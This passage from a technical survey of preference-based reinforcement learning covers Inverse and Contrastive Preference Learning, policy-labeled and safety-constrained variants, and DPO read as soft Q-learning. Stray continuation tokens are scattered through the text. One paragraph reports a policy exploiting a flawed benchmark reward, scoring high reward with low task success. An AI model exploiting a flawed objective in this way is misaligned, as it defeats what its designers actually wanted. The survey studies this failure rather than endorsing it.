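| Walker, expert data | 107.8 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 108.5 ± 0.6 |
| Lift, skilled operators | 96.8 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 91.8 ± 5.9 | 97.6 ± 2.9 |
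| Lift, mixed operators | 86.8 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 86.8 ± 6.0 | 87.2 ± 5.3 |
| Can, skilled operators | 74.5 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 69.7 ± 5.9 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
| Can, mixed operators | 56.3 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 50.5 ± 6.5 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |

IPL beat Preference Transformer on five of the eight tasks with less than a tenth of the parameters. Compared with the plain reward model, IPL had a higher average on only two tasks, came within 5% on four, and did clearly worse on hopper with expert data and walker with replay data. Hejna and Sadigh count the near-ties as equal, so they describe IPL as the same or better on six of the eight tasks.

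Implementation mattered more than the choice between IPL and an explicit reward model. On hopper with replay data, the plain reward model scored 11.6 when Kim's group ran it and 70.2 when Hejna and Sadigh did. That difference is far larger than any gap between IPL and Hejna and Sadigh's own reward model. They attribute their higher score to careful tuning and to training on random parts of each segment.

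They also found that IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 for the plain reward model. They attribute this to IPL having no reward network that could pass on its errors. But almost all of the difference comes from one task, hopper with replay data, where the reward model's standard deviation was 35. Without that task, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the reward model.

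IPL has 278,537 parameters and the plain two-stage system has 348,426, so removing the reward network saves only about 20%. The saving can matter when networks are very small. In one test, Hejna and Sadigh gave each method about 14,000 parameters and used a version of IPL without the separate V-network. With 500 comparisons, IPL opened a drawer 90% of the time, compared with 13% for the reward-model system. On a button-pressing task, however, the reward-model system did better at every amount of data.

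Dropping the reward network also leaves fewer settings to choose, although IPL adds λ. Training a reward network requires deciding how long to train it, which usually means setting aside some comparisons, and these are expensive to collect.

A second experiment varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 4,000 on five robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. A program labeled each comparison by choosing the segment with the higher true reward. IPL had the higher success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of task and dataset size, and the reward model had the higher rate in the other nine. Four of IPL's wins were on an assembly task where neither method succeeded more than 6% of the time. IPL did better at pressing a button, with 90% success against 78% at 4,000 comparisons, and worse at sweeping an object into a hole, with 66% against 71%.

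These figures come from the best point on each method's average learning curve. This favors methods that improve and then get worse, as IPL sometimes did.

### Reward and policy move together

Two-stage training usually keeps the reward fixed while the policy learns, but in IPL both change at once. Hejna and Sadigh call this a core limitation and say it sometimes makes learning less stable.

The cause is that the implied reward, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), depends on V. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5 and leads to a state where V is also 5. With γ = 0.99, the implied reward is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05. If the next update raises V to 5.5, the implied reward drops to −0.445, even though Q is unchanged and nobody has provided a new label. The following update to Q then has to restore the fit to the comparisons, which in turn changes the target for V.

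On the locomotion tasks, IPL's performance often peaked before the end of training. With early stopping, it would have beaten Preference Transformer on hopper with replay data, where its score in the table was lower. Researchers can choose when to stop by measuring a simulated robot's true score, but people who rely on comparisons because they can't write down a reward don't have that score.

IPL's changing reward also matters for alignment, because researchers can't test a finished reward before a policy trains against it. A reward calculated halfway through training may differ from the one the final agent has learned, so the most informative check comes after the agent is trained.

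### Later comparisons

In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran their own implementation of IPL on the same four locomotion tasks. It scored below the 2023 figures on all four, with 56.1 instead of 73.6 on hopper with replay data and 42.3 instead of 59.9 on walker with replay data. Their plain reward model scored higher than IPL on three of the four tasks. IPL's results also varied more, with an average standard deviation of 15.1, compared with 12.6 for the reward model.

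Gao and colleagues say that details such as reward normalisation can have a large effect on scores. A two-stage system can normalise rewards after fitting the reward model and before training the policy. IPL has no such intermediate point, and relies on the penalty to keep rewards at a reasonable scale.

Another experiment used a robotic hand that manipulates a pen, again with human labels. IPL scored about 12 on both datasets, and the plain reward model scored about 14. Imitating the segments that people preferred scored 36 on one dataset and 31 on the other.

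*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the methods on eight MetaWorld tasks, using new recordings from agents that were still learning. With 500 simulated labels, IPL beat the plain reward model on three tasks and lost on five, with average success rates of 24% and 40%. Doubling the labels gave the same three wins and five losses. The largest gap was on opening a drawer, where IPL succeeded 19% of the time and the reward model 98%. In the 2023 test with 500 comparisons, the two were almost level on this task, at 62% and 66%. The two tests used different recordings, and the 2024 scores average the last five policies of each run instead of taking the best point, which lowers the score of a method that peaks early.

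Another reason to give the 2023 locomotion scores less weight is that a high score is weak evidence that a method learned what people wanted. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms learn good policies even if every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. These algorithms avoid straying from the recorded behaviour, which is sometimes enough to do well. The hopper and walker recordings come from D4RL, a collection in which later researchers have reported this problem.

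The comparisons show that a Q-function can learn from people's choices without a reward network, with slightly fewer parameters and slightly less tuning. They don't show that it produces better policies than a well-tuned reward model, and the claim that it is more consistent has not held up.

### Extensions of the idea

Bui and colleagues apply the same substitution to teams, where the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. They give each agent its own Q-function and put a weighted sum of these into the preference loss. A more flexible combination makes the loss non-convex and tends to overfit small datasets. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated StarCraft battles and on robots with several controllers, with preference labels from rules and from a language model.

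Another approach is to do most of the learning before using any comparisons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) first uses unlabelled recordings to learn where each action tends to lead. A list of a few hundred numbers, z, then represents each task and determines its Q-function, so the comparisons are needed only to find z. If everything else stays fixed, finding z is a convex problem, so it avoids IPL's moving target.

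Yang and colleagues got better results by letting the rest of the system change as well. On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and 2,000 simulated labels, the average score rose from 663 to 847. The reward and the policy both change during training in this version too, so those changes may do less harm when the networks start with a good model of the environment. Adding an explicit reward model to the same system lowered the average to 714. Yang and colleagues did not test IPL itself, but this comparison is more direct than most because both versions start from the same pre-trained networks.

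## Fitting a policy to comparisons: Contrastive Preference Learning

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) removes the reward network, but its implied reward still depends on value estimates that change during training. Hejna and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people judge segments by regret instead of partial return. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), trains only a policy, using supervised learning.

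### From advantages to log-probabilities

Under the regret model, a segment's score is the sum of its optimal advantages. Hejna and colleagues use an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy, so the advantage of an action is β log π\*(a|s). Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves an expression that contains only the optimal policy. Training replaces π\* with a network π and minimises

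loss = −log logistic( β [ log π(σ⁺) − log π(σ⁻) ] ).

Here σ⁺ is the preferred segment, σ⁻ is the rejected one, and log π(σ) is the discounted sum of log π(a|s) over the segment's steps. The experiments set γ = 1, which makes π(σ) the product of the policy's probabilities for the recorded actions. If β is 0.1 and the policy gives the two segments probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, their scores differ by 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.139, and the model predicts a 53.5% chance that a person prefers the first segment.

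For the robot arm, the policy outputs a single action, and the log-probability is minus the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. The loss therefore falls when the policy's actions move closer to the actions in preferred segments than to those in rejected ones.

CPL's loss doesn't use the next state. IPL can learn where an action leads from unlabelled recordings, but CPL has to learn about an action's consequences entirely from the labels. Like IPL, CPL reduces to DPO when each segment is a single action from the same state and the penalty uses a reference policy.

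### What normalised probabilities guarantee

Contrastive Preference Learning fits a policy directly instead of fitting a network of advantages and deriving the policy from it. In every state, optimal advantages must make exp(A(s,a)/β) sum to 1 over all actions, and enforcing this on a large network is intractable when actions are continuous. A policy satisfies this condition automatically because its probabilities always sum to 1.

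This also removes the shift problem that IPL needed a penalty to handle. With β = 0.1, adding 0.1 to every advantage would multiply every probability by e, or about 2.7, so they would no longer sum to 1.

Hejna and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret model and provide unlimited comparisons, CPL recovers the optimal policy for their reward. When γ = 1, the proof shortens the segments one step at a time. If the fit is perfect, the learned score minus the true score is the same for every segment. When the scores are exponentiated and summed over every possible last action of one segment, that last step contributes a factor of 1 to both the learned and the true side, so it drops out. Repeating this removes one segment entirely and reduces the other to a single action, whose learned and true advantages must be equal.

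"Contrastive Preference Learning" also proves that, with any amount of data, the policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward. For a learned policy π, one such reward is β log π(a|s). Under that reward, any other policy loses β times its KL divergence from π at each state it visits, so none does better than π. The same argument applies to every policy, including an untrained one, so the result ensures that the learned advantages are coherent but not that the reward reflects what anyone wanted.

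### Many policies with the same loss

The theorem's assumption of unlimited data is important. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where people have compared only the first two and preferred each half the time. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two actions. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the lowest possible loss, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which make the policy usually take the action that nobody has judged.

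Even when people always prefer the first action to the second, the loss approaches zero as the second action's probability approaches zero, and the third action can still have a probability of 0.99. Normalisation prevents a policy from shifting the scores of all actions by the same amount, but the policy can lower the scores of all the actions in the data and move the spare probability to other actions.

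This is the usual situation, because state-action combinations normally far outnumber comparisons. Fitting the policy is then like logistic regression with more unknowns than data points. The loss is convex, so in the tabular case training won't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but many policies can achieve the minimum loss.

### Giving the rejected segment less weight

To favour policies that stay close to the recordings, Hejna and colleagues adapt a change from earlier work by Gaon An and colleagues. They multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

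loss = −log logistic( β [ log π(σ⁺) − λ log π(σ⁻) ] ).

This example uses the earlier probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The table shows the logit, the number inside the logistic function, before and after doubling both probabilities.

| Probabilities of preferred and rejected segments | Plain logit | Logit with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.139 | −0.011 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.024 |

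Doubling doesn't change the plain loss, but it lowers the loss with λ. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the loss with λ therefore favours those that make the recorded actions more likely.

An example with a robot's squared distances shows the effect. Suppose that from the same state, a person preferred an action of 0.3 to an action of 0.1. If the policy outputs x, the plain logit is proportional to (x − 0.1)² − (x − 0.3)² = 0.4x − 0.08. This rises with x, so training pushes the policy past 0.3 to the largest action allowed. With λ = 0.5, the best output is 0.5, which still overshoots the preferred action, but training no longer pushes the policy to the limit.

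When λ is below 1, the formula is no longer the regret model, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. Even unlimited labels may not lead to the optimal policy. In the table, the policy makes the preferred segment four times as likely as the rejected one, yet the logit of −0.011 means the predicted probability of choosing the preferred segment is slightly less than 50%.

Hejna and colleagues also tried adding an imitation term to the loss and measuring log-probabilities relative to a reference policy, but using λ worked best in their experiments. Before using any preferences, they usually trained the policy to imitate all the recorded segments. This pretraining improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

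### Robot-arm experiments with simulated labels

The main experiments use six tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a mediocre policy, recorded 2,500 attempts, and cut out segments of 64 steps. They then trained an expert agent that always succeeded, and used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. In each pair, they labeled the segment with less regret as preferred.

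They tested two kinds of dataset. The dense one has 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, or about 3.1 million comparisons. The sparse one has 20,000 segments, each used in only one of its 10,000 comparisons. This table gives the percentage of successful attempts when the policy received object positions and other measurements as input. The CPL scores are from the original work, as reprinted by Cho and colleagues.

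| Task | Recorded attempts | CPL, dense labels | CPL, sparse labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 55.6 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Pressing a button | 15.6 | 24.5 | 29.8 |
| Opening a door | 54.0 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| Opening a drawer | 60.1 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| Sliding a plate | 34.4 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 42.3 | 70.4 | 81.2 |

CPL also beat a policy that imitated only the best recordings, so it did more than copy good attempts. With sparse labels, it outperformed the earlier methods, including a two-stage system built on Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), on five of the six tasks. When learning from camera images with dense labels, CPL beat the IQL system on four tasks and tied on one, but the two were about equal with sparse labels.

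CPL's lead was larger with dense labels than with sparse ones, although its average was about the same (67% and 68%). This is partly because the two-stage system sometimes got worse with more comparisons. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the two-stage system's reward model was undertrained. They had tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings for larger datasets, so retuning the reward model might have reduced CPL's lead.

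The reductions in training time and model size are clearer than the difference in performance. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses CPL as its policy learner because supervised learning avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning. However, CPL has to process whole segments at once, which takes a lot of GPU memory when the segments are long.

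The labels in these experiments come from the regret model that CPL assumes, so the results show that CPL works when its assumption is true. The two-stage system assumes partial return, but this may not hurt it much, since using the exact advantage as a reward leads to the same optimal policy. A bigger concern is that no person could provide such labels. Even with an efficient sorting method, ranking 2,500 segments would take about 25,000 comparisons, and people would have to judge regret as accurately as the expert agent.

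As with IPL, each score is the highest point on the average learning curve. This makes CPL look better because CPL can easily overfit its training data.

### Results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on the human comparisons of hopping and walking robots that Hejna and Sadigh had used for IPL.

| Task | Plain reward model | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert data | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
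| Walker, replay data | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper, expert data | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

The results are mixed, with CPL far ahead on hopper with expert data and far behind on walker with replay data. To explain the walker result, Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels didn't follow the regret model, because one person had provided them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but people who label data for a company also often work from written rules.

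CPL also relied on another learned model in this test. Hejna and colleagues first used at most 500 human comparisons per task to train a separate network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer. They then used its predictions to label many more pairs, and trained the policy on those. The network scores whole segments instead of single actions, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense, but its errors can pass to the policy just as a reward model's can. It also gives people a model of preferences that they can test before they train the agent, which CPL otherwise lacks.

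### Taking account of who produced the segment

Cho and colleagues object that CPL doesn't use regret. CPL scores an action as Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), where Q\* assumes the agent will act optimally from then on. They define negative regret as Q^π(s,a) − V\*(s), where π is the policy that produced the segment. The two are equal only if that policy acts optimally after the action.

Suppose a skilled driver does best on a fast road and a poor driver does best on a slow one. Comparisons of each driver's trips favour the road that suits that driver. If the data don't record who was driving, the labels seem to contradict each other, and a learner may attribute this to chance. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch.

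Their solution, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), records the policy behind each segment. They prove that Q\*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) equals β times the expected discounted sum of KL(π‖π\*) over the states that π visits afterwards. Each action's score therefore becomes

β [ log π\*(a|s) − (expected sum of later divergences between π and π\*) ].

As in CPL, the network being trained replaces π\*. Calculating the extra term exactly would require running the old policy again from every step, so PPL instead uses the rest of the recorded segment as a single sample, averages over the next L steps, and keeps the factor λ on the rejected segment. If L is 0, PPL reduces to CPL.

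Cho and colleagues made new MetaWorld recordings, some from policies with a 50% success rate and some from a mixture of policies with 20% and 50% success rates. A program again calculated the labels using an expert agent. This table gives the average success rate over the six tasks.

| Recordings and labels | Imitating preferred segments | Reward model and IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% policies, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
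| 50% policies, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed policies, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL had a higher average than the reward-model system in all four settings while using about 6% as many parameters, although it won only 14 of the 24 individual comparisons. CPL did worse on average than simply imitating the preferred segments, which is a serious result for CPL because imitation ignores the rejected segments.

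It is less clear that CPL failed because it lacked policy labels. On the original CPL datasets, PPL and CPL scored about the same, at 65% and 64% with dense labels. The new recordings include the steps after each success, which Hejna and colleagues had cut, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their preference labels may be noisier. PPL also scored 17 points higher than CPL on the dense data from 50% policies, where differences between policies should matter least.

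A further experiment helps separate these explanations. Cho and colleagues replaced the policy labels with the assumption that each segment came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions. This adds no information about the real policy and only gives more weight to later actions, from 1 for the first action in a segment to 2 for those at least L steps in. On recordings from 50% policies, this version did almost as well as PPL, so most of PPL's gain there can't have come from knowing the policy. On mixed recordings, it did much worse than PPL, which is better evidence that policy labels help.

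On the door task in these experiments, PPL achieved the highest total reward of any method but a fairly low success rate. Cho and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's hand-written reward can be exploited. PPL never saw that reward directly, but its preference labels came from an expert trained on it. This matters for alignment because removing the reward model doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a bad objective if the preferences already contain the flaw.

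*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies the same idea to text, measuring the policy relative to a reference model. On Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model won 60.1% of comparisons after this training and 44.5% after DPO. It won even more, 63.9%, after Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which doesn't model regret and learns from individual answers marked as good or bad.

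Assmus and colleagues also model judgements as depending on the policy people are watching, but don't fit the choices with a logistic loss. In each round, their algorithm, SP3O, shows pairs of segments from the current policy to several raters and converts their votes into an estimated difference in value. If 7 out of 10 prefer one segment, the estimate is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. It then makes that segment's actions more likely in proportion to the estimate, with a limit on the size of each change. SP3O outperformed an online version of DPO in most tests on robots and language models, especially on long tasks. But it needs new comparisons in every round, while CPL can learn from a fixed dataset.

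### Adding a safety constraint

A single preference can combine several concerns. Someone comparing two drives may choose the faster one even though the car nearly hit a pedestrian. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) ask people which segment performs the task better and whether each segment is safe. Their method, PreSa, fits one policy to both kinds of feedback without a reward model or a separate model of safety.

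For the preferences, PreSa uses the CPL loss with a reference policy. For safety, it adds up log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over a segment, multiplies the sum by a constant, and subtracts the average score of all segments. The logistic function turns the result into a probability that the segment is safe. A policy does well on this measure if it makes safe segments more likely and unsafe ones less likely. Training then minimises

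CPL loss + ν ( δ − average probability of the correct safety label ).

The number δ is the required average, and ν is a weight that training adjusts. When the average falls below δ, ν rises and safety counts for more.

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on simulated robots and cars with 10,000 labelled pairs. They chose the preferred segment by total reward, so the experiments also test the CPL loss on labels that break its assumption that preferences follow regret. An agent counts as safe if its average cost from events such as collisions stays within a set limit. PreSa met the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks they report in detail. A two-stage system with separate reward and cost models met it on 5, and a policy that imitated only the safe segments met it on 7.

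This safety came with a lower average reward on those tasks, 0.24 on a normalised scale compared with 0.33 for the two-stage system. Imitating whole recordings known to be safe did about as well as PreSa, with 13 safe tasks and an average reward of 0.29, but it required the true costs. Designers can adjust the balance between safety and reward by changing δ. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, below the limit of 1, and lowered the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54.

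The constraint applies only to the average over recorded segments, so a policy can meet it while still making a few very dangerous segments likely. Gong and colleagues prove that this average will be close to the average on new segments, assuming the new segments come from the same source as the recordings. They present this as assurance that the policy will remain safe when people use it, but the trained policy behaves differently from whatever produced the recordings and may reach situations they don't contain.

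They also ran a small study with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People judged 85% of PreSa's drives to be safe, compared with 63% for the two-stage system. CPL reached 77% when it learned from overall preferences that combined performance and safety, so the separate safety labels seem to have helped.

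## Fitting a language model: direct preference optimization read as soft Q-learning

The loss in Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) closely resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), which came out a few months earlier and was designed for language models. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They derived the loss by treating a whole answer as a single action. A year later, *From r to Q* derived the same loss by treating each token as an action. The new derivation leaves training unchanged but gives each token a score, and it is why people sometimes describe a DPO-trained model as a Q-function. It's less clear how much we can infer from that description about what the model has learned.

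### The original derivation

In the 2023 derivation, the prompt x is the only state and the complete answer y is the only action. Nothing follows the answer, so its Q-value is simply its reward r(x,y), and the best penalised policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute this sum. DPO avoids it by solving the equation for the reward:

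r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula when both answers respond to the same prompt. Replacing π\* with the model in training, π, gives the loss

loss = −log logistic( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Computing it takes four numbers per comparison, the probability of each answer under each of the two models.

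The term β log Z(x) is the soft value of the prompt, V(x). In the two-token example it is log 3.456 = 1.240, the same value we got by working backwards through the tokens.

A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes have the same weight, β times the logistic function of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5β. If the preferred answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, the weight drops to 0.12β, and if it is lower by 2, the weight rises to 0.88β. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. In the 2023 experiments, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

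Those experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summary better than a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a two-stage system trained with PPO. When human raters compared the two systems' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. These results are evidence that the loss works, but they don't measure what happens inside an answer.

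### The token-level derivation

PPO estimates a value for every unfinished answer, but the original derivation of DPO considers only complete answers. Rafailov and colleagues try to remove this mismatch in *From r to Q*. Their Q includes the reference policy, but the derivation is easier to follow if we keep the two separate. Here s₀ is the prompt, sₜ is the text after t tokens, and aₜ is the next token. The sums run over all the tokens in one answer.

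1. Invert the Bellman equation at each token: r(sₜ,aₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁).
2. Add this up over the answer: total reward = Σ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ].
3. Regroup the terms. The first token subtracts V(s₁), which pairs with Q(s₁,a₁) from the second token, and so on down the answer. The value of a finished answer is 0, because no reward follows it. Only Q(s₀,a₀) has no partner, so add and subtract V(s₀): total reward = V(s₀) + Σ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) ].
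4. Replace each advantage with its log-probability ratio: total reward = V(s₀) + Σ β log(π\*(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)).
5. Subtract the totals of two answers. Both start from s₀, so V(s₀) cancels.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole answer. Putting the difference from step 5 into the Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives exactly the 2023 direct preference optimization loss.

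### What the cancellation needs

The two answers must share a prompt. Otherwise, the values of the two prompts don't cancel, and the loss has no term to account for the difference.

The formula also requires complete answers. If a person compares unfinished texts, the value of each ending state stays in the sum. Suppose the person sees only the first token of each answer in the two-token example. Under the partial-return model, they choose A and B equally often because neither has received any reward yet, but the best policy's log-ratios give A a 60.7% chance of being chosen. Training on these labels would teach the model to open with A and B equally often, which is not the best policy. If people judge by regret instead, the formula also holds for unfinished text, which is why CPL can learn from short segments.

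The last requirement is that transitions are deterministic, because step 1 uses the recorded next state in place of the average over all possible next states. Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation beyond text to diffusion models, which generate an image by repeatedly removing noise. In these models, the action is the next version of the image, so it determines the next state.

### Shaping and the representation theorem

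Giving up the reward network would be costly if a policy could express only some objectives. The representation theorem in *From r to Q* rules this out, up to a change called potential-based shaping. Two token-level rewards r and r′ are equivalent if there is a function Φ of the state, the potential, such that

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

A potential Φ works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward for moving up and loses the same amount for moving back down, so the total depends only on where it starts and ends. If Φ is 0 for every finished answer, shaping changes the total reward of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, −Φ(prompt). People's predicted choices between complete answers therefore stay the same, and so does the best policy, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved for ordinary rewards in 1999.

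With the soft value V as the potential, the shaped reward is r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). By the Bellman equation, this equals the advantage Q(s,a) − V(s), which is β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). So for any token-level reward, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are that reward after shaping, which proves the theorem and also identifies the policy.

The 2023 paper has a matching theorem for whole answers, where two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one for which Z(x) = 1, and DPO represents that one. In the two-token example, subtracting 1.240 from the reward of every answer gives this reward.

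For text, the token-level theorem adds less than it first appears to. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. So if two token-level rewards give every answer the same total, the difference between the rewards accumulated by each state is a potential that turns one into the other. A reward for each sound step of reasoning is then equivalent to a reward given only at the end, as long as their totals agree. This matters for alignment because people may care which steps earn the reward, and DPO can't learn that from comparisons of complete answers.

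### The example, token by token

The table shows what the best policy's implicit rewards look like in the two-token example.

| Answer | True reward of each token | True total | Implicit reward of each token | Implicit total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0, then 2 | 2 | 0.194, then 0.566 | 0.760 |
| AB | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0.194, then −1.434 | −1.240 |
| BA | 0, then 1 | 1 | −0.240, then 0 | −0.240 |
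| BB | 0, then 1 | 1 | −0.240, then 0 | −0.240 |

The first token never earns a reward, but its implicit reward is +0.194 for A and −0.240 for B. Implicit rewards here are advantages, so the one for A already includes the benefit of the good second token that can follow it. The second token of BA earns 1, but its implicit reward is 0 because both tokens that can follow B earn 1, so neither is a better choice.

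As before, only the differences between totals match the true rewards. AA's total exceeds BA's by 0.760 + 0.240 = 1, the true difference, so the predicted probability that a person prefers AA to BA is 0.731. The value −0.240 does not mean that people penalized the token B.

### How much the Q-function reading shows

Any language model, trained or not, is the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. Rafailov and colleagues point this out, and it follows from inverting the Bellman equation with the logits as Q-values. In the two-token example, a model that opens with B 90% of the time is optimal for a reward of 0.588 for a first B and −1.609 for a first A, even though nobody wanted that reward. Describing a model as an optimal Q-function therefore can't be evidence that training went well.

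DPO training also doesn't determine the level of the Q-values that the logits represent, because its loss contains only probabilities, which don't change when every Q-value in a state shifts by the same amount. One can therefore read only advantages from the model. Getting values from them takes a further assumption, for example that all the reward comes at the last token. Then V changes by exactly the advantage at each earlier token, rising from 1.240 at the start to 1.434 after a first A.

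Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, make a stronger objection. The optimal policy and its value satisfy soft Bellman consistency at every token:

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) = r(sₜ,aₜ) − β log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)).

If a policy and a value function satisfy this equation everywhere, they must be the optimal ones. DPO uses the equation only in summed form, over the whole answer, so errors at individual tokens can cancel. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO does no credit assignment, meaning that it does not identify which steps made an answer good or bad. They regard this as a serious problem for mathematical reasoning, where a few tokens often decide whether an answer is correct.

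### Whether totals can teach individual steps

The two-token example supports their objection when the comparisons cover only some of the possible responses. Suppose people compare only AA and BA, however many times, and prefer AA 73.1% of the time. All three policies in this table fit those comparisons perfectly.

| Policy | First A | First B | A after A | A after B | AA minus BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
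| The best policy | 0.194 | −0.240 | 0.566 | 0 | 1 |
| All the credit to the first token | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All the credit to the second token | 0 | 0 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 1 |

Other comparisons remove the ambiguity. AA and AB share their first token, so comparing them shows only how good the second token is after A. Comparing BA with BB does the same after B. With all three kinds of comparison and enough labels, only the best policy fits. "No credit assignment" is therefore too strong a description of the loss. Because the token probabilities in each state must add up to 1, a model that ranks every possible answer correctly, by the correct margins, has the correct advantage at every token.

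Training can move a token's logit in the wrong direction on the way to this solution, because the loss multiplies the log-probability of every token in an answer by the same weight. For example, a model might store a separate logit for each token in each state, start at the reference policy, and learn from a single comparison in which AA beats BA. With β and the learning rate both at 1, one update raises the logit of a first A by 0.5 and the logit of A after A by 0.25. It also lowers the logit of A after B by 0.25, although BA is as good as BB. The error disappears only after enough comparisons in which AA beats BB raise that logit again.

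Real answers contain hundreds of tokens, and most unfinished texts occur in the data once or never. A language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns about an error in one answer can carry over to similar errors elsewhere. Any useful credit assignment has to come from this generalization, which neither derivation covers.

Rafailov and colleagues' argument for this reading is compatible with much of the above. They argue that DPO always fits the optimal advantage for some reward, and that the data determine how close that advantage is to the one for the true reward. The representation theorem removes one possible obstacle, since some policy has the right scores. They also suggest that if a model can learn which steps are good from total scores alone, people could judge only the final result of a long task, such as a web search followed by an answer, and the model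 could still learn how to search.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) offers partial support for this. It proves a bound on how much data DPO needs when transitions are deterministic and the policies DPO can learn include the optimal one. The bound depends on how well the data cover individual states and actions, which often requires much less than covering whole sequences. In robotics, many paths pass through the same state, so evidence from one path helps with another. This advantage disappears in text, because the final state contains the entire answer, so covering states means covering whole answers.

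Experiments give mixed evidence on whether DPO learns meaningful scores for individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues show summaries in which a DPO model gives low scores to factual errors. But the scores are nearly uniform in an example from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), and *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest scores keep changing during training.

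Reading DPO as soft Q-learning also shows where extra information could go. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score every sentence of an answer on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity. They multiplied each token's implicit reward by its sentence's score, which amounts to using a different β for each sentence. On Arena-Hard, this raised the win rate from 29.4% with DPO to 30.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 25.9% to 27.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both gains are within the benchmark's margin of error of about 2 points.

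### A harder target than the reward

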